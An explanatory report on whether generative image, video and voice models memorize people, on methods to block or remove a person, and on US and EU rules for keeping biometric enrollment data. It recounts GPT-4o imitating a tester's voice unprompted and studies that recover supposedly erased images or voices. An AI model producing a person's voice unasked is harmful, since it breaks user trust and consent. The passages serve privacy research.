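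If the figures do hold for individual videos, a positive result on AnimateDiff is about 13 times as likely for a training video as for a video outside the training set (12.6% against 1%). For Mira, it is about five times as likely. A positive result might add to a plaintiff's other evidence, but it wouldn't settle a case. A negative result is very weak evidence that a video wasn't used in training, because the test would miss about seven in eight AnimateDiff training videos.

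People can also deliberately make a video model reproduce a clip, which can easily be mistaken for extraction. In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and trained only a small extra input until the model produced one chosen picture. With an input of eight lists of 1,024 numbers, about 33 kilobytes, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced almost the same image from any starting noise. They got similar results with a clip on CogVideoX-2b, a small open video model. The extra input captured the general content about 20 times sooner than the exact appearance, so partway through training the model produced new pictures of what looked like the same subject.

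In these experiments, the 33-kilobyte input contains the information about the picture, and the weights supply what faces, animals or vehicles look like in general. Someone who shows a model reproducing a private clip therefore has to show what input they gave it. If they trained the input on the clip, the result is almost no evidence of whether the developer trained the model on the clip.

### Seedance 2.0 and a voice from a photograph

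In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video and sound together. Pan Tianhong, founder of the video channel Mediastorm, tried it with a photograph of his face. He told viewers that the voice in the resulting video closely matched his own, though he had supplied no prompt or recording. "The AI still knew what voice belonged to that face," he said (CGTN, 2026). The model also recreated his office and showed him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

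The same day, the operators of Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese video app, said they would stop accepting photos or videos that look like real people as references, TechNode reported in *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Jimeng and a second app, Doubao, also began requiring users to record their own image and voice before making an avatar. In CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, the model blocks input images that contain real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

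Several reports confirm that Pan made the claim and that ByteDance changed the product, but they don't establish that the model had learned his voice. Pan judged the match himself, and none of the three news reports gives a similarity score, a blind listening test or the number of attempts. A model that guesses a person's age, sex and build from a photograph and picks a typical voice will also sometimes produce one close to the real voice without having learned it.

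The office is harder to explain as a guess, unless part of it was visible in the photograph. Pan is a popular video maker, so his face, voice and workplace presumably appear together in a lot of public footage. A model that learns pictures and sound together could link them, as Stable Diffusion links a celebrity's name to a face. If the account is accurate, this seems to me more likely than a guess. But ByteDance has not disclosed the training data, and its statements reported at the time did not explain the voice.

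Researchers could settle this by generating speech from photographs alone, for a few hundred people with many public videos and a few hundred with none. They would then measure whether each generated voice is closer to the person's real voice than to the voices of strangers of the same age, sex and accent. If the model had learned particular people, only the first group should match. Outsiders can't easily run this test now that ByteDance blocks real faces. Even a positive result would mainly concern people with a lot of public footage, like Pan. Verma and colleagues found that an image model needed a few hundred pictures of someone before it could draw them, and a video model may well need a comparable amount of footage.

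Later products make this kind of evidence harder to interpret. Seedance 2.5, launched in July, accepts up to ten audio clips as references (ByteDance, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026), so a matching voice may come from the user's upload. In November, after a video appeared with a character who looked and sounded like the actor Peng Yuchang, his studio alleged that somebody had used his facial features without permission in AI training and face blending. Face blending converts several faces into lists of numbers, mixes them and renders the result as a new face (Jiang, *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns*, 2026). Blending Peng's face this way would require a photograph of him, but not a model trained on him.

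### Speech systems with an entry for each speaker

Older multi-voice speech generators often stored a table with one row for each training speaker. *Speaker Generation* (Stanton, Shannon and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system of this kind. Each row holds 64 to 256 numbers, and a row of 128 numbers takes 512 bytes. Training adjusts the rows along with the shared weights. To speak as a particular person, the software feeds that person's row into the network with the text.

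Anyone who has the file can get a training speaker's voice out of such a system without an attack, by picking a row and typing a sentence. Stanton and colleagues measured how well this works, using distances between voice templates (1 minus their cosine similarity). In a collection of 1,100 American speakers with 30 minutes of speech each, the typical synthetic voice was 0.14 from the real recordings of the same person and 0.30 from the closest other speaker. In a public collection with about 12 minutes per speaker, the distances were 0.42 and 0.51, so the likeness was weaker, but the typical synthetic voice was still closer to the right person than to any other speaker.

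They also limited how much information a row could carry about its speaker, measured in units that are presumably nats (about 1.44 bits each). With about 100 units per speaker, or 18 bytes, the distance to the person's own recordings was 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.22 without a limit. With 20 units it was 0.33, no closer than the nearest other speaker at 0.32.

A speaker's 18-byte row is smaller than the 22 bytes of weights that Stable Diffusion has for each of its training pictures. The argument that a model is too small to contain its training photographs therefore gives little reassurance about voices. A row records only how one person differs from other speakers, because the shared weights already encode how people talk. A large modern model could have room for a great many people's voices, although that doesn't mean it has stored them.

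The Google system was designed to invent new voices by learning how the rows are distributed and drawing new ones at random. Its results are the nearest thing to a leakage test on a speech generator. In the American collection, a typical invented voice was 0.24 from the closest training speaker, the same distance as training speakers were from each other. These are medians, so a handful of near-copies could have gone unnoticed, and nobody tried to make the system produce them.

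If a company deletes a person's row from a voice model's speaker table, the software can no longer call up that voice directly, but the shared weights still hold whatever they learned from the recordings. Reproducing the voice later by fitting a new row to a fresh recording would not prove that the old data survived, because the system can also fit rows for people it was never trained on.

### Cloners that imitate a short sample

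Most current voice cloners have no such table and work from a voice sample supplied each time. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that leading models can imitate people outside the training data, which makes getting such a model to forget one speaker an unusual problem.

When a voice model clones someone, that person's identity comes from the sample recording. If the model has retained the identity of a training speaker, it could only be in the weights, which are shared across all speakers. This might show up in two ways. The model might imitate training speakers better than other people, which would be a basis for testing whether someone's voice was in the training data. Or it might produce a training speaker's voice when it is given no sample.

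The second possibility is easy to test in principle. Kim and colleagues use the fact that Meta's speech model VoiceBox can speak without a voice sample, in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. A researcher could generate hundreds of thousands of sentences this way, look for voices that recur, and compare them with the training speakers. To rule out chance matches, the researcher would also compare them with speakers the developers had kept out of training. The extraction from Stable Diffusion similarly looked for images that the model generated repeatedly.

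No one appears to have published such a test on a modern sample-based cloner. No one seems to have tried the equivalent for recordings either, which would be to give the model the opening seconds of a training clip with its transcript and check whether it reproduces the rest with the same pauses and intonation. Until someone does, claims that the weights hold all of the training voices, or none of them, remain untested.

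### Conversational models and the GPT-4o incident

A conversational speech model takes in audio and produces audio without turning everything into text in between. Its voice could come from the shared weights, from a preset voice the company supplies, or from the user, whose speech is part of the input.

OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report published in August 2024, that the model had on rare occasions imitated the user's voice during testing. In the published example, the model suddenly shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices recorded with voice actors and added a separate program that ends the conversation if the output doesn't match the chosen voice. The company reported that this program caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests.

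The model accidentally cloned the tester's voice from the conversation itself, which required no earlier recording of the tester, though people sometimes cite the incident as a leak of training data. The model had probably learned to continue a recording and briefly continued the wrong speaker. The incident does show that a model that can clone voices can do so without being asked, so a company that offers a conversational assistant has to check the voice of every reply, not only the requests.

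The incident does not show whether GPT-4o could produce the voice of someone in its training data who was not in the conversation. No extraction test of this seems to have been published for GPT-4o or the models that followed it.

### Speech recognisers

The best evidence of memorization in speech models comes from recognisers, which turn speech into text. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022), Amid, Thakkar and colleagues at Google covered the names in a recogniser's training recordings with noise and had it transcribe the result. It filled the gap with the correct name 11.8% of the time, and with some name from the training set 55.2% of the time.

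The words recovered from a speech recogniser can identify the speaker in a private recording or somebody they mention, although the recogniser can't reproduce a voice because it doesn't produce sound. Membership tests also exist for networks that learn general features of speech from unlabelled audio. Tseng, Kao and Lee found in 2021 that an attacker could often tell whether such a network's training data included a particular recording or a particular speaker. The speaker-level test is more useful to someone who suspects that a company trained on their voice but doesn't know which recordings it used.

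### Why an impostor would not bother

Even if a training speaker's voice could be extracted from a voice-cloning model, an impostor would probably find it easier to clone the person from a recording. Extraction would require the model's weights or a very large number of queries, a way to recognise the right voice among the outputs, and a target whom the model had memorized. Cloning from a recording requires only a few seconds of speech, which most people with a public profile have already put online. Developers took much of their training audio from the public web, so the people whose voices are most likely to be in the weights are often the easiest to clone from recordings.

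Extraction would matter more for people whose voices can't be found in public recordings, such as callers recorded by a company that later trained on the calls, or someone whose only recording has been taken offline. A model that could reliably reproduce a person's voice from a photograph would extend the danger to people whose picture an impostor has but whose voice the impostor can't find. But on the most plausible reading of the Seedance account, the model could do this only for people who already had many videos online, and an impostor could copy the voice from any of those.

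## Can a person be removed from a trained model?

A company can remove what a person's recordings contributed to a model's weights, or it can stop the model from producing that person's face or voice, but doing one doesn't achieve the other. Kim and colleagues retrained Meta's voice cloner VoiceBox from scratch without ten of its speakers, so the new weights contained nothing learned from those people. Given a three-second clip of one of them, the new model imitated the voice almost as well as the old one had (a similarity of 0.687, against 0.708). Blocking a voice can stop the imitation while leaving what the model learned from the recordings in its weights.

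### Deleting the files

A company can remove a person from an instant voice clone by deleting the recordings and any templates made from them, unless it also used the recordings for general training. For a professional clone, it also has to delete the adapter. The law sets deadlines for deleting some of these files.

Deletion doesn't change a shared model that the company has already trained on the recordings, and it doesn't stop another customer from uploading a clip of the same person later.

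### Filtering, and the list it needs

A filter compares the face or voice in a request, or in the finished output, with a list of people who have opted out. It does not change the model's weights, so it works only on the company's own servers.

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tested a filter on StyleTTS2, an openly released voice cloner. The filter used a speaker-recognition program to compare each reference clip with recordings of blocked speakers. If the clip scored above 0.86, the program's default threshold, against any of them, the filter replaced it with a clip of somebody else. With one person on the blocklist, the similarity between that person's sample and the output fell from 0.88 to 0.63, about what a stranger scores on this program. But everyone else's similarity also fell, from 0.87 to 0.63, so the filter was evidently replacing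 nearly every clip. When the researchers told the software who was on the blocklist, the other voices stayed at 0.87. A higher threshold would presumably have helped.

Longer lists produce more false matches. PatientDesk's voice check has a false match rate of 0.45%, so if the comparisons are independent, a customer compared with a list of 100 strangers has a 36% chance of matching at least one. With 10,000 people on the list, a company needs a false match rate of about one in a million to turn away no more than 1% of innocent customers.

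The list also requires a service to be able to recognise the people it refuses to generate. The method in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) keeps a pool of voice templates of everyone who has opted out. A person who never enrolled would have to hand over a sample to be included. If the pool leaked, a thief would have templates of the people who asked not to be cloned, and some generators can produce speech directly from a template.

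Some measures partly avoid this problem. Because a filter only compares templates, it can use versions transformed with a secret so that a generator can't read them. A hosted service can instead keep no list and accept only people who pass a live check, as PatientDesk does for cloning. CapCut's rule against input images with real faces needs no list either.

### Steering the model during generation

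Instead of refusing a request, the software can alter the model's intermediate calculations while it generates. Lee and colleagues do this to F5-TTS, another open voice cloner. For each layer and each generation step, they average the numbers the layer produces for 30 other speakers, giving *P*. If *X* is what the layer produces for the person who opted out, then *X* − *P* points towards what is distinctive about them. Scaling that difference to length 1 gives a direction *S*, and the software replaces *X* with

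*X′* = *X* − α(*X* · *S*)*S*.

Setting α to 1 would remove everything along *S*. They use 1.2 and apply it only in the layers and steps where the person differs most from the average.

The method needs one recording and no training. It lowered similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten people in the training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten people outside it. This is only a partial success, since a cruder method scored 0.106 on the same program. Lee and colleagues report no loss for other speakers, but they assume that the software steers only for people who opted out. In a live service, the software would first have to recognise those people, and it would make the same kinds of errors as a filter.

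Software can steer a model away from memorized pictures without a list of people, because copying has general warning signs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, measured how much the image normally changes at each step in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Memorized prompts cause abnormally large changes, which the software pulls back into the normal range. In their tests, the method detected memorized prompts with an AUC above 0.999 and left no copies, adding about 0.01 seconds per image.

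*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) describes a method for detecting copying before generation starts. The method runs the network on pure noise, with and without the prompt, and measures how strongly and in which direction the prompt pushes the prediction. If these measurements suggest memorization, the method adjusts the prompt.

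Both methods leave the picture in the weights, and anyone running their own copy of the model can switch them off. They also aren't designed to stop a new picture of the same person.

### Does editing remove a memorized picture or hide it?

Pruning sets selected weights to zero. Two methods, NeMo and Wanda, prune the weights that react most to a memorized caption. They appear to work on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Given the original captions and ten attempts per picture, the unedited model reproduced 98% of a set of memorized pictures at least once. That fell to 20% after pruning with NeMo and to zero after pruning with Wanda.

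In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) then started from the caption's encoding, the numbers that the image network receives in place of the words, and adjusted it for 50 steps to make the pruned model draw the picture. This recovered 99% of the pictures after pruning with NeMo and 72% after pruning with Wanda.

Such a search could reproduce a picture by storing it in the encoding instead of drawing it from the model's weights. An encoding of 77 lists of 768 numbers takes about 237 kilobytes, and Saglietti and colleagues needed only 33 kilobytes to make a model reproduce a picture of their choice. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore ran the same search on pictures the model had not memorized. The search reproduced almost none of them in 50 steps, and it needed more than 500 to reproduce an arbitrary picture. The pruned weights must therefore still have held most of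 what was needed to draw the memorized pictures.

The search requires the picture itself, so it is more useful for testing deletion than for recovering an unknown face. Pruning protects against someone who types the old caption, but it doesn't show that the picture is gone from the model.

The same experiments suggest why pruning fails. Searches from 100 random starting points all found encodings that produced the same memorized picture, and those encodings were widely scattered. Each pruning method also selected different weights depending on which encoding triggered the picture, so there was no small, fixed set of weights to remove.

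*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) seems to contradict this. Attention heads are the units that decide how much each part of the image draws on each word of the prompt. When the model copies a training picture, a few heads in the first four of the 16 layers that read the prompt behave very differently with the prompt than without it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, damping three heads in each of those four layers cut the average similarity to the training picture from 0.51 to 0.16. The images matched their prompts somewhat less well, with the score falling from 0.30 to 0.26.

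The two results are compatible if the model uses the heads to get from a caption to the picture, while the picture itself is spread through the weights. Lian and colleagues block the usual route, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found others. The November method chooses heads separately for each prompt, so it might catch some unusual encodings that fixed pruning misses, but the main tests used captions already known to cause copying. The method can't delete anything from the model because it doesn't change the weights.

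Retraining the whole network on the encodings that triggered memorized pictures did much better. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for such encodings for each picture and trained the model to produce similar but different pictures from them, mixing in ordinary pictures to preserve quality. After five passes, the search recovered only 2% of the memorized pictures, and image quality improved slightly. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, it recovered 6%. The same training didn't work when confined to a small LoRA adapter. SISS, an earlier method for removing single pictures, left 39% recoverable, and two methods designed to erase broad concepts left 97% and 98%.

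The 2% figure comes from the same kind of search that the model was trained to resist, so a different search might find more. Developers also need a list of the pictures the model has memorized, which exists only for a few old models. Because the replacement pictures resemble the originals, the model may still be able to draw a famous person whose portrait it can no longer copy.

### Editing the weights to block a face

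Arc2Face draws a person from a face template. Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, retrained it to draw somebody else, whom they call the anchor, when it receives the target's template. If *e*(·) is the original model's noise prediction for a given template, the edited model learns to predict

*e*(anchor) − η[*e*(target) − *e*(anchor)].

With η at 0, the model learns only to draw the anchor. That wasn't enough in a trial on ten people, where the output still had a similarity of 0.56 to the target. A positive η also pushes the output away from the target's features.

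In tests on 50 people, removed one at a time, similarity to the target fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while similarity for other people fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. The edit changed 4.29% of the weights. Training all the weights instead lowered similarity for other people to 0.29. An anchor too close to the target weakened the removal, and one too far away spoiled the images. Cancino Estrada and colleagues leave removing several people in turn to future work.

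Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, edit only the image encoder, the part of a portrait generator that turns an uploaded photograph into numbers. They swap another face into the target's photograph, see which numbers change most, and train the encoder to shift those. With one person removed, similarity between the output and the photograph was 0.01 for that photograph, 0.15 for other photographs of the same person, and still 0.55 for people who had not been removed. Results were similar with five people removed. The edited encoder also works in other generators that use the same encoder, but anyone with the original can easily undo the edit by putting it back.

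### Editing the weights to block a voice

Kim and colleagues' best method uses VoiceBox's ability to speak without a voice sample, in a voice that varies with the starting noise. Given a blocked person's clip, the model learns to produce what the original model would have said without one, while it continues learning to match everyone else's samples. A blocked person's clip therefore produces a different random voice each time, so an attacker has no fixed substitution to reverse.

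Lertpetchpun and colleagues instead train StyleTTS2 to use a random permitted speaker's voice when it is given a clip of a blocked person. A stronger version also penalizes the model for staying close to any blocked voice. The table compares both versions with steering. Each study used its own scoring program, so the numbers are comparable only within a study.

| Method and model | People blocked | In the training data? | Similarity to blocked voice, before and after | Similarity for other voices, before and after |
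|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, VoiceBox | 10 | Yes | 0.708, 0.169 | 0.649, 0.631 |
| Kim and colleagues, VoiceBox | 1 | No | 0.678, 0.186 | 0.649, 0.630 |
| Lee and colleagues, steering F5-TTS | 10 | Yes | 0.657, 0.477 | Assumed unchanged |
| Lee and colleagues, steering F5-TTS | 10 | No | 0.668, 0.488 | Assumed unchanged |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues with penalty, StyleTTS2 | 1 | Yes | 0.88, 0.48 | 0.87, 0.87 |
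| Lertpetchpun and colleagues with penalty, StyleTTS2 | 15 | Yes | 0.88, 0.71 | 0.87, 0.85 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues with penalty, StyleTTS2 | 100 | Yes | 0.88, 0.72 | 0.87, 0.78 |

The VoiceBox result is the strongest. Recordings of different real people averaged 0.09 on that program and recordings of the same person 0.66, so 0.169 is close to the score for two different people. Listeners rated the likeness between sample and output at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. Scores for permitted speakers who sounded like a blocked one fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. But the training took 145,000 steps, more than a quarter of the 500,000 used to build the model. When Lee and colleagues reran the method on F5-TTS, it took 430 hours on two graphics processors, lowered the blocked voices' scores only to 0.510 and cut the other voices' scores from 0.678 to 0.549. The method's success may therefore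 depend on the model.

The 0.48 for StyleTTS2 is a worse result than it looks. A stranger's voice scores about 0.63 on that program, so 0.48 means the output had moved away from ordinary voices altogether. The output's word error rate rose from 2.7% to 7.9%, and its naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5.

With 100 people blocked, the gap between blocked and permitted voices mostly disappeared, partly because the permitted voices got worse. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also warn that the replacement voice usually resembles another blocked person, with an average best match of 0.91 or more. But using a random permitted speaker's clip instead gives similar scores (0.91 for 15 people and 0.94 for 100). The score is poor evidence of a leak because any voice will resemble someone in a group that large.

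Somebody with the edited weights can try to undo the block. Kim and colleagues trained the edited VoiceBox further on 15 minutes of speech from each of the ten blocked people. This restored the voices, at a similarity of 0.735, but the model lost much of its ability to clone anyone else. Training on one minute per person did not restore the voices. Kim and colleagues argue that the longer training amounts to building a new voice model for those ten people, which an attacker could do with other software. That is a fair point about impostors, who can use an unblocked cloner, but it doesn't establish that the edit removed what the weights had learned.

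### Retraining without the data

Retraining from scratch is the only one of these methods that certainly removes a person's contribution. The VoiceBox experiment gives a rough idea of how large that contribution was. The original model cloned the ten training speakers better than outsiders (0.708 against 0.649), but retraining without them closed only about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap probably came from the recordings, which may have been easier to imitate.

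An image model that draws people from their names should respond differently, because the likeness comes from its weights. If it were trained without pictures of a person, it couldn't learn their face.

To remove a person by retraining, the developer first has to find every picture of them. Searching captions for a name can miss most of the pictures, as it did for Thandiwe Newton, whose first name used to be spelled differently. Uncaptioned pictures are even harder to find, because the developer would have to compute a face template for everyone in the training set. Retraining is too expensive to repeat for each request, so a developer would probably collect requests and leave those people out of the next model. Until then, the old model remains in use unless a court or regulator orders its destruction.

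### Prevention before training

Removing duplicates is the easiest precaution. Software turns each picture into a list of numbers and keeps one picture from each group with nearly identical lists. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that developers of newer image models have done this more carefully, which reduces memorization. But Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who carried out the 2023 extraction from Stable Diffusion, removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and could still extract about three-quarters as many pictures as before. Deduplication also keeps different photographs of the same person, so a model can still learn a well-photographed face.

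Differential privacy, which Yao tried on adapters, gives a guarantee instead of a reduction. A claim about a person requires the guarantee to cover all of that person's data, not just one picture. Training with the person's data is then almost as likely to produce any given model as training without it. At ε = 0.1, ignoring δ, the two probabilities differ by at most about 11%.

To achieve this, the software works out separately how each example would change the weights, giving a list *g*ᵢ. It shrinks any list longer than a limit *C*, adds them up and adds noise:

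update = (1/*B*) [Σᵢ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/|*g*ᵢ|) + σ*C* · *z*],

where *B* is the number of examples in the batch, σ sets the noise level and *z* holds one random number for each weight. No example can add more than *C* to the sum, and the noise hides what it did add.

This is difficult for image generators because the total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights, so with σ at 1 the noise has a length of about 30,000*C*. A batch of 1,000 examples can contribute at most 1,000*C*, so the noise is at least 30 times larger. Averaging over many steps cancels some of the noise, but each step weakens the privacy guarantee. Carlini and colleagues found that training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 this way failed even at an ε of about 50, which guarantees practically no privacy.

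Researchers get better pictures by starting from a model trained without noise on public images and protecting only the private data they add later. That could help a service's own customers, but it doesn't protect people whose pictures were in the public set.

### What a company could truthfully tell someone

| What the company did | What it could truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Deleted the recordings, templates and adapter, and never trained a shared model on them | We have deleted your data. |
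| Deleted the same files after training a shared model on them | We have deleted our files, but we still use a model trained on them. |
| Filters or steers | We try to refuse requests for your face or voice, and we keep something that lets us recognise you. |
| Edited the weights | The model did not reproduce you in the tests we ran. |
| Retrained without the data and deleted the old model | Nothing in the new model comes from your recordings, but it may still imitate you from a new sample. |
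| Trained with person-level differential privacy at a small ε | The model is almost what it would have been without your data. |

To make the statement about retraining, the company must also check where its other training data came from. If it retrains on speech or pictures generated by the old model, the new model can pick up something the old one learned from the deleted recordings. If the company has released the old weights, it can make its statements only about the copies it controls.

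## How long may a service keep enrollment data?

In Illinois and Colorado, a company must destroy a customer's face or voice template once the reason for collecting it has ended, and no later than three years (Illinois) or two years (Colorado) after the customer's last contact with the company. Texas allows up to a year after the purpose ends, but a change that took effect in January 2026 may exempt avatar and voice-cloning services. European law sets no number of years but gives the customer a right to erasure. The state laws give enrollment recordings much less protection than the templates computed from them, although anyone with a recording can compute the template again.

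### Illinois

BIPA applies to any private company that possesses a biometric identifier, meaning a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry. Under subsection (a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15*, the company must publish a retention schedule and guidelines for permanently destroying the data. It must destroy the data by the time the initial purpose for collecting it ends or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The company must follow its schedule unless a warrant or subpoena prevents it.

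On a plain reading, the word "initial" means a company doesn't get a later deadline if it finds another use for a template, such as training a model.

A company also can't wait to write its retention schedule. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois Appellate Court* summarizes a case in which the defendant had no schedule until four years after it first held the plaintiff's biometric data. The trial court ruled for the defendant, but the appellate court reversed, holding that the duty to write the policy begins when a company first possesses the data. Under that holding, an avatar service needs a policy from its first enrollment.

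Under subsection (b), a company must get a written release before collecting an identifier. It must also first tell the person in writing that it is collecting the identifier, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use the data. The definitions, as amended by the Illinois General Assembly in August 2024, allow an electronic signature, so an app can meet these requirements with a few screens.

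The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, and lists voiceprints but not voice recordings. The three-year limit therefore applies to the template made from a selfie, but not to the selfie itself. Companies also dispute whether a template they use only to generate speech or pictures counts as an identifier, which the next section covers.

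### Texas

Section 503.001 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* covers the same list of identifiers. A company must inform the person and get their consent, but not necessarily in writing. It must destroy the identifier within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the purpose for collecting it expires.

Since 1 January 2026, these Texas rules have not applied to training, processing or storing identifiers as part of developing "or otherwise offering artificial intelligence models or systems", unless somebody uses the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. An avatar service could argue that storing a customer's template is part of offering an AI system, and that the system depicts people rather than identifying them. Checking that the person enrolling matches the uploaded recording does look like identification, but a separate exemption covers AI systems that prevent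 fraud and identity theft, which is the purpose of the check. If a court accepted both arguments, Texas would set no deadline for deleting a departing customer's template.

There is also a case for a narrower reading. If a company captures an identifier to train an AI system and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the destruction deadline and penalties apply again. That suggests the legislature was thinking mainly of training data, not of files a company keeps for a particular customer.

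Under the same amendment, a company can't assume consent merely because someone's photograph is on the internet, unless the person in it made it public. By implication, someone who posts their own selfie may have consented. The rule does little for people who never enrolled and whose pictures end up in training data, because the exemption for AI development covers training and applies to the whole section.

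### Colorado

Colorado's amendments, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024), took effect in July 2025 and apply to companies that hold any number of biometric identifiers, however small. A company's written policy must require it to delete an identifier by the earliest of three dates:

- the day it achieves the initial purpose for collecting the identifier;
- 24 months after the customer last interacted with the company;
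- 45 days after the company decides that it no longer needs to store the identifier, in a review that it must carry out at least once a year. It can extend this by another 45 days if the number or complexity of the identifiers makes that necessary.

The annual review is the main practical difference from Illinois. A company has to check every year whether it still needs a template, and can't just keep it until the two years are up.

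Colorado's definitions also fit generative services better. The state defines a biometric identifier as data from technological processing of a person's characteristics that *can* be used to identify them uniquely, and its examples include a facial template and a voiceprint. Arc2Face, the image generator described earlier, generates images of people from the same ArcFace templates that recognition systems use, so its input would meet this definition even if nobody used it to recognise anyone.

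The same law also defines "biometric data", which covers only identifiers that a company uses or intends to use for identification. The deletion dates and the duty to notify customers apply to identifiers, while the specific duty to get consent applies to biometric data. A service that generates faces without ever identifying anyone may therefore have to notify its customers and delete identifiers on schedule, but not need consent under this law.

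Companies also can't sell, lease or trade identifiers. They can't refuse to serve a customer who won't provide one, unless the service needs it. A voice-cloning service needs a sample of the voice, but it is harder to argue that the company needs permission to use that sample for research.

### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes the selfie and the voice recording as well as the template. Four of its articles matter most for retention.

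Article 5 of the GDPR limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose (data minimization). They may not keep it in identifiable form longer than that purpose requires or reuse it for an incompatible one. Article 25 requires companies to build these limits into their systems, so that by default they process only the data each purpose needs and store it only as long as necessary. A service that keeps everything unless the customer deletes it is hard to reconcile with that default.

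Article 9 gives biometrics the special-category protection mentioned in Biometric Update's *Grok's image processing feature is a mass violation of biometric privacy laws*. It forbids processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, and for a consumer service the usual exception is explicit consent. Article 9 clearly covers a template used for an identity check, but it may not cover one used only as input to a generator. That template is still personal data, so the other three articles apply to it.

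Article 17 gives people the right to erasure. A company must erase a person's data without undue delay when it no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. Among other exceptions, the company may keep data it needs to defend a legal claim. If it has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants it erased, which could matter for a published adapter.

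### One month of use

Suppose a customer enrolls on 1 January 2027, makes avatar videos until 31 January and then leaves. How long the company may keep the data depends largely on how they leave. Deleting the avatar ends the purpose for which the company collected the data. If they just stop opening the app, the company can argue that it is keeping the avatar in case they return.

| Law | Customer deletes the avatar on 31 January 2027 | Customer drifts away and has no further contact with the company |
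|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Template due for destruction, with no grace period in the act | By 31 January 2030 at the latest |
| Texas, if the AI exemption doesn't apply | Within a reasonable time, by 31 January 2028 at the latest | A year after the purpose expires, on a date open to argument |
| Colorado | Template due for deletion that day | By 31 January 2029 at the latest, or earlier after an annual review |
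| European Union | All personal data, without undue delay | When the company no longer needs it, on a schedule it must be able to justify |

The third column assumes that the customer has nothing more to do with the company. In Illinois and Colorado, the outer limit runs from the customer's last interaction with the company, not with the feature. Somebody who tries a Google avatar for a month and then only reads Gmail is still interacting with Google, so on a literal reading Illinois's three years and Colorado's two years do not begin. The company would then have to delete the template only when its purpose ended. Colorado's annual review helps here. If a company reviewed the unused avatar on 31 January 2028 and decided that it was no longer needed, it would have until 16 March to delete the template, or until 30 April with the extension.

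The laws also treat the stored files differently. They cover the template most clearly, particularly if the company used it to check the customer's identity. The American deadlines probably don't apply to the selfie or the voice recording, since Illinois excludes photographs and none of the three states lists a voice recording as an identifier. A company could destroy the template on time, keep the selfie and compute a new template from it in a fraction of a second. European law avoids this gap because it covers both the template and the selfie.

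None of the three state laws mentions adapters, which are separate files each made for one customer. A European customer could probably have their adapter erased, because it relates to one identifiable person. In the United States, its status depends on whether courts treat weights as holding a biometric identifier. A cautious company would delete the adapter with the template, because deletion takes little effort and the file has no use once the customer leaves.

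### The schedules that services publish

Several companies use a three-year limit that resembles the one in Illinois, but they start the clock at different points.

In *Your data and using AI features on YouTube*, Google promises to delete the face and voice recordings behind a YouTube avatar if the user doesn't use or access them for three years. Users can also delete them at any time by deleting the avatar. This time limit is better for the user than the one in the Illinois law, since it runs from the last use of the recordings, and watching YouTube doesn't reset it. But it is a year longer than Colorado's limit for identifiers. The promise of automatic deletion also doesn't explicitly cover templates and other data derived from the recordings, though it would make little sense to keep that data once the recordings are gone.

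Finished videos are kept on a different schedule. By default, YouTube stores the prompts and outputs of its AI features with the user's account for up to 18 months, and keeps deleted items for up to 30 more days. It keeps outputs that aren't connected to an account for up to three years. A user who deletes their avatar but not this history leaves videos of their face in storage.

YouTube's likeness detection, which searches new uploads for AI-altered videos of people who have signed up, has a looser time limit. According to Google's *Likeness detection on YouTube*, Google keeps the selfie video, the person's legal name and the template for up to three years after they last signed in to YouTube, so someone who signs in regularly will never reach the limit. Keeping the data that long is reasonable while the search is running, because the search can't work without the template. Google deletes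 all three if the person turns the feature off, but information from their government ID stays in their payments profile until they delete it there.

Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, keeps two sets of voice data on different terms. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Descript confirms that the speaker is the customer by creating voiceprints from the customer's consent statement and the audio they are editing. It keeps the voiceprints until they have served their purpose, or for up to three years after the customer last opened their account. Descript may keep training data from its voice clones in research datasets after separating it from the customer's account, and gives no date for deleting it. For avatars, outside vendors collect the face geometry and hold it under the same limit as the voiceprints, and Descript has no access to it.

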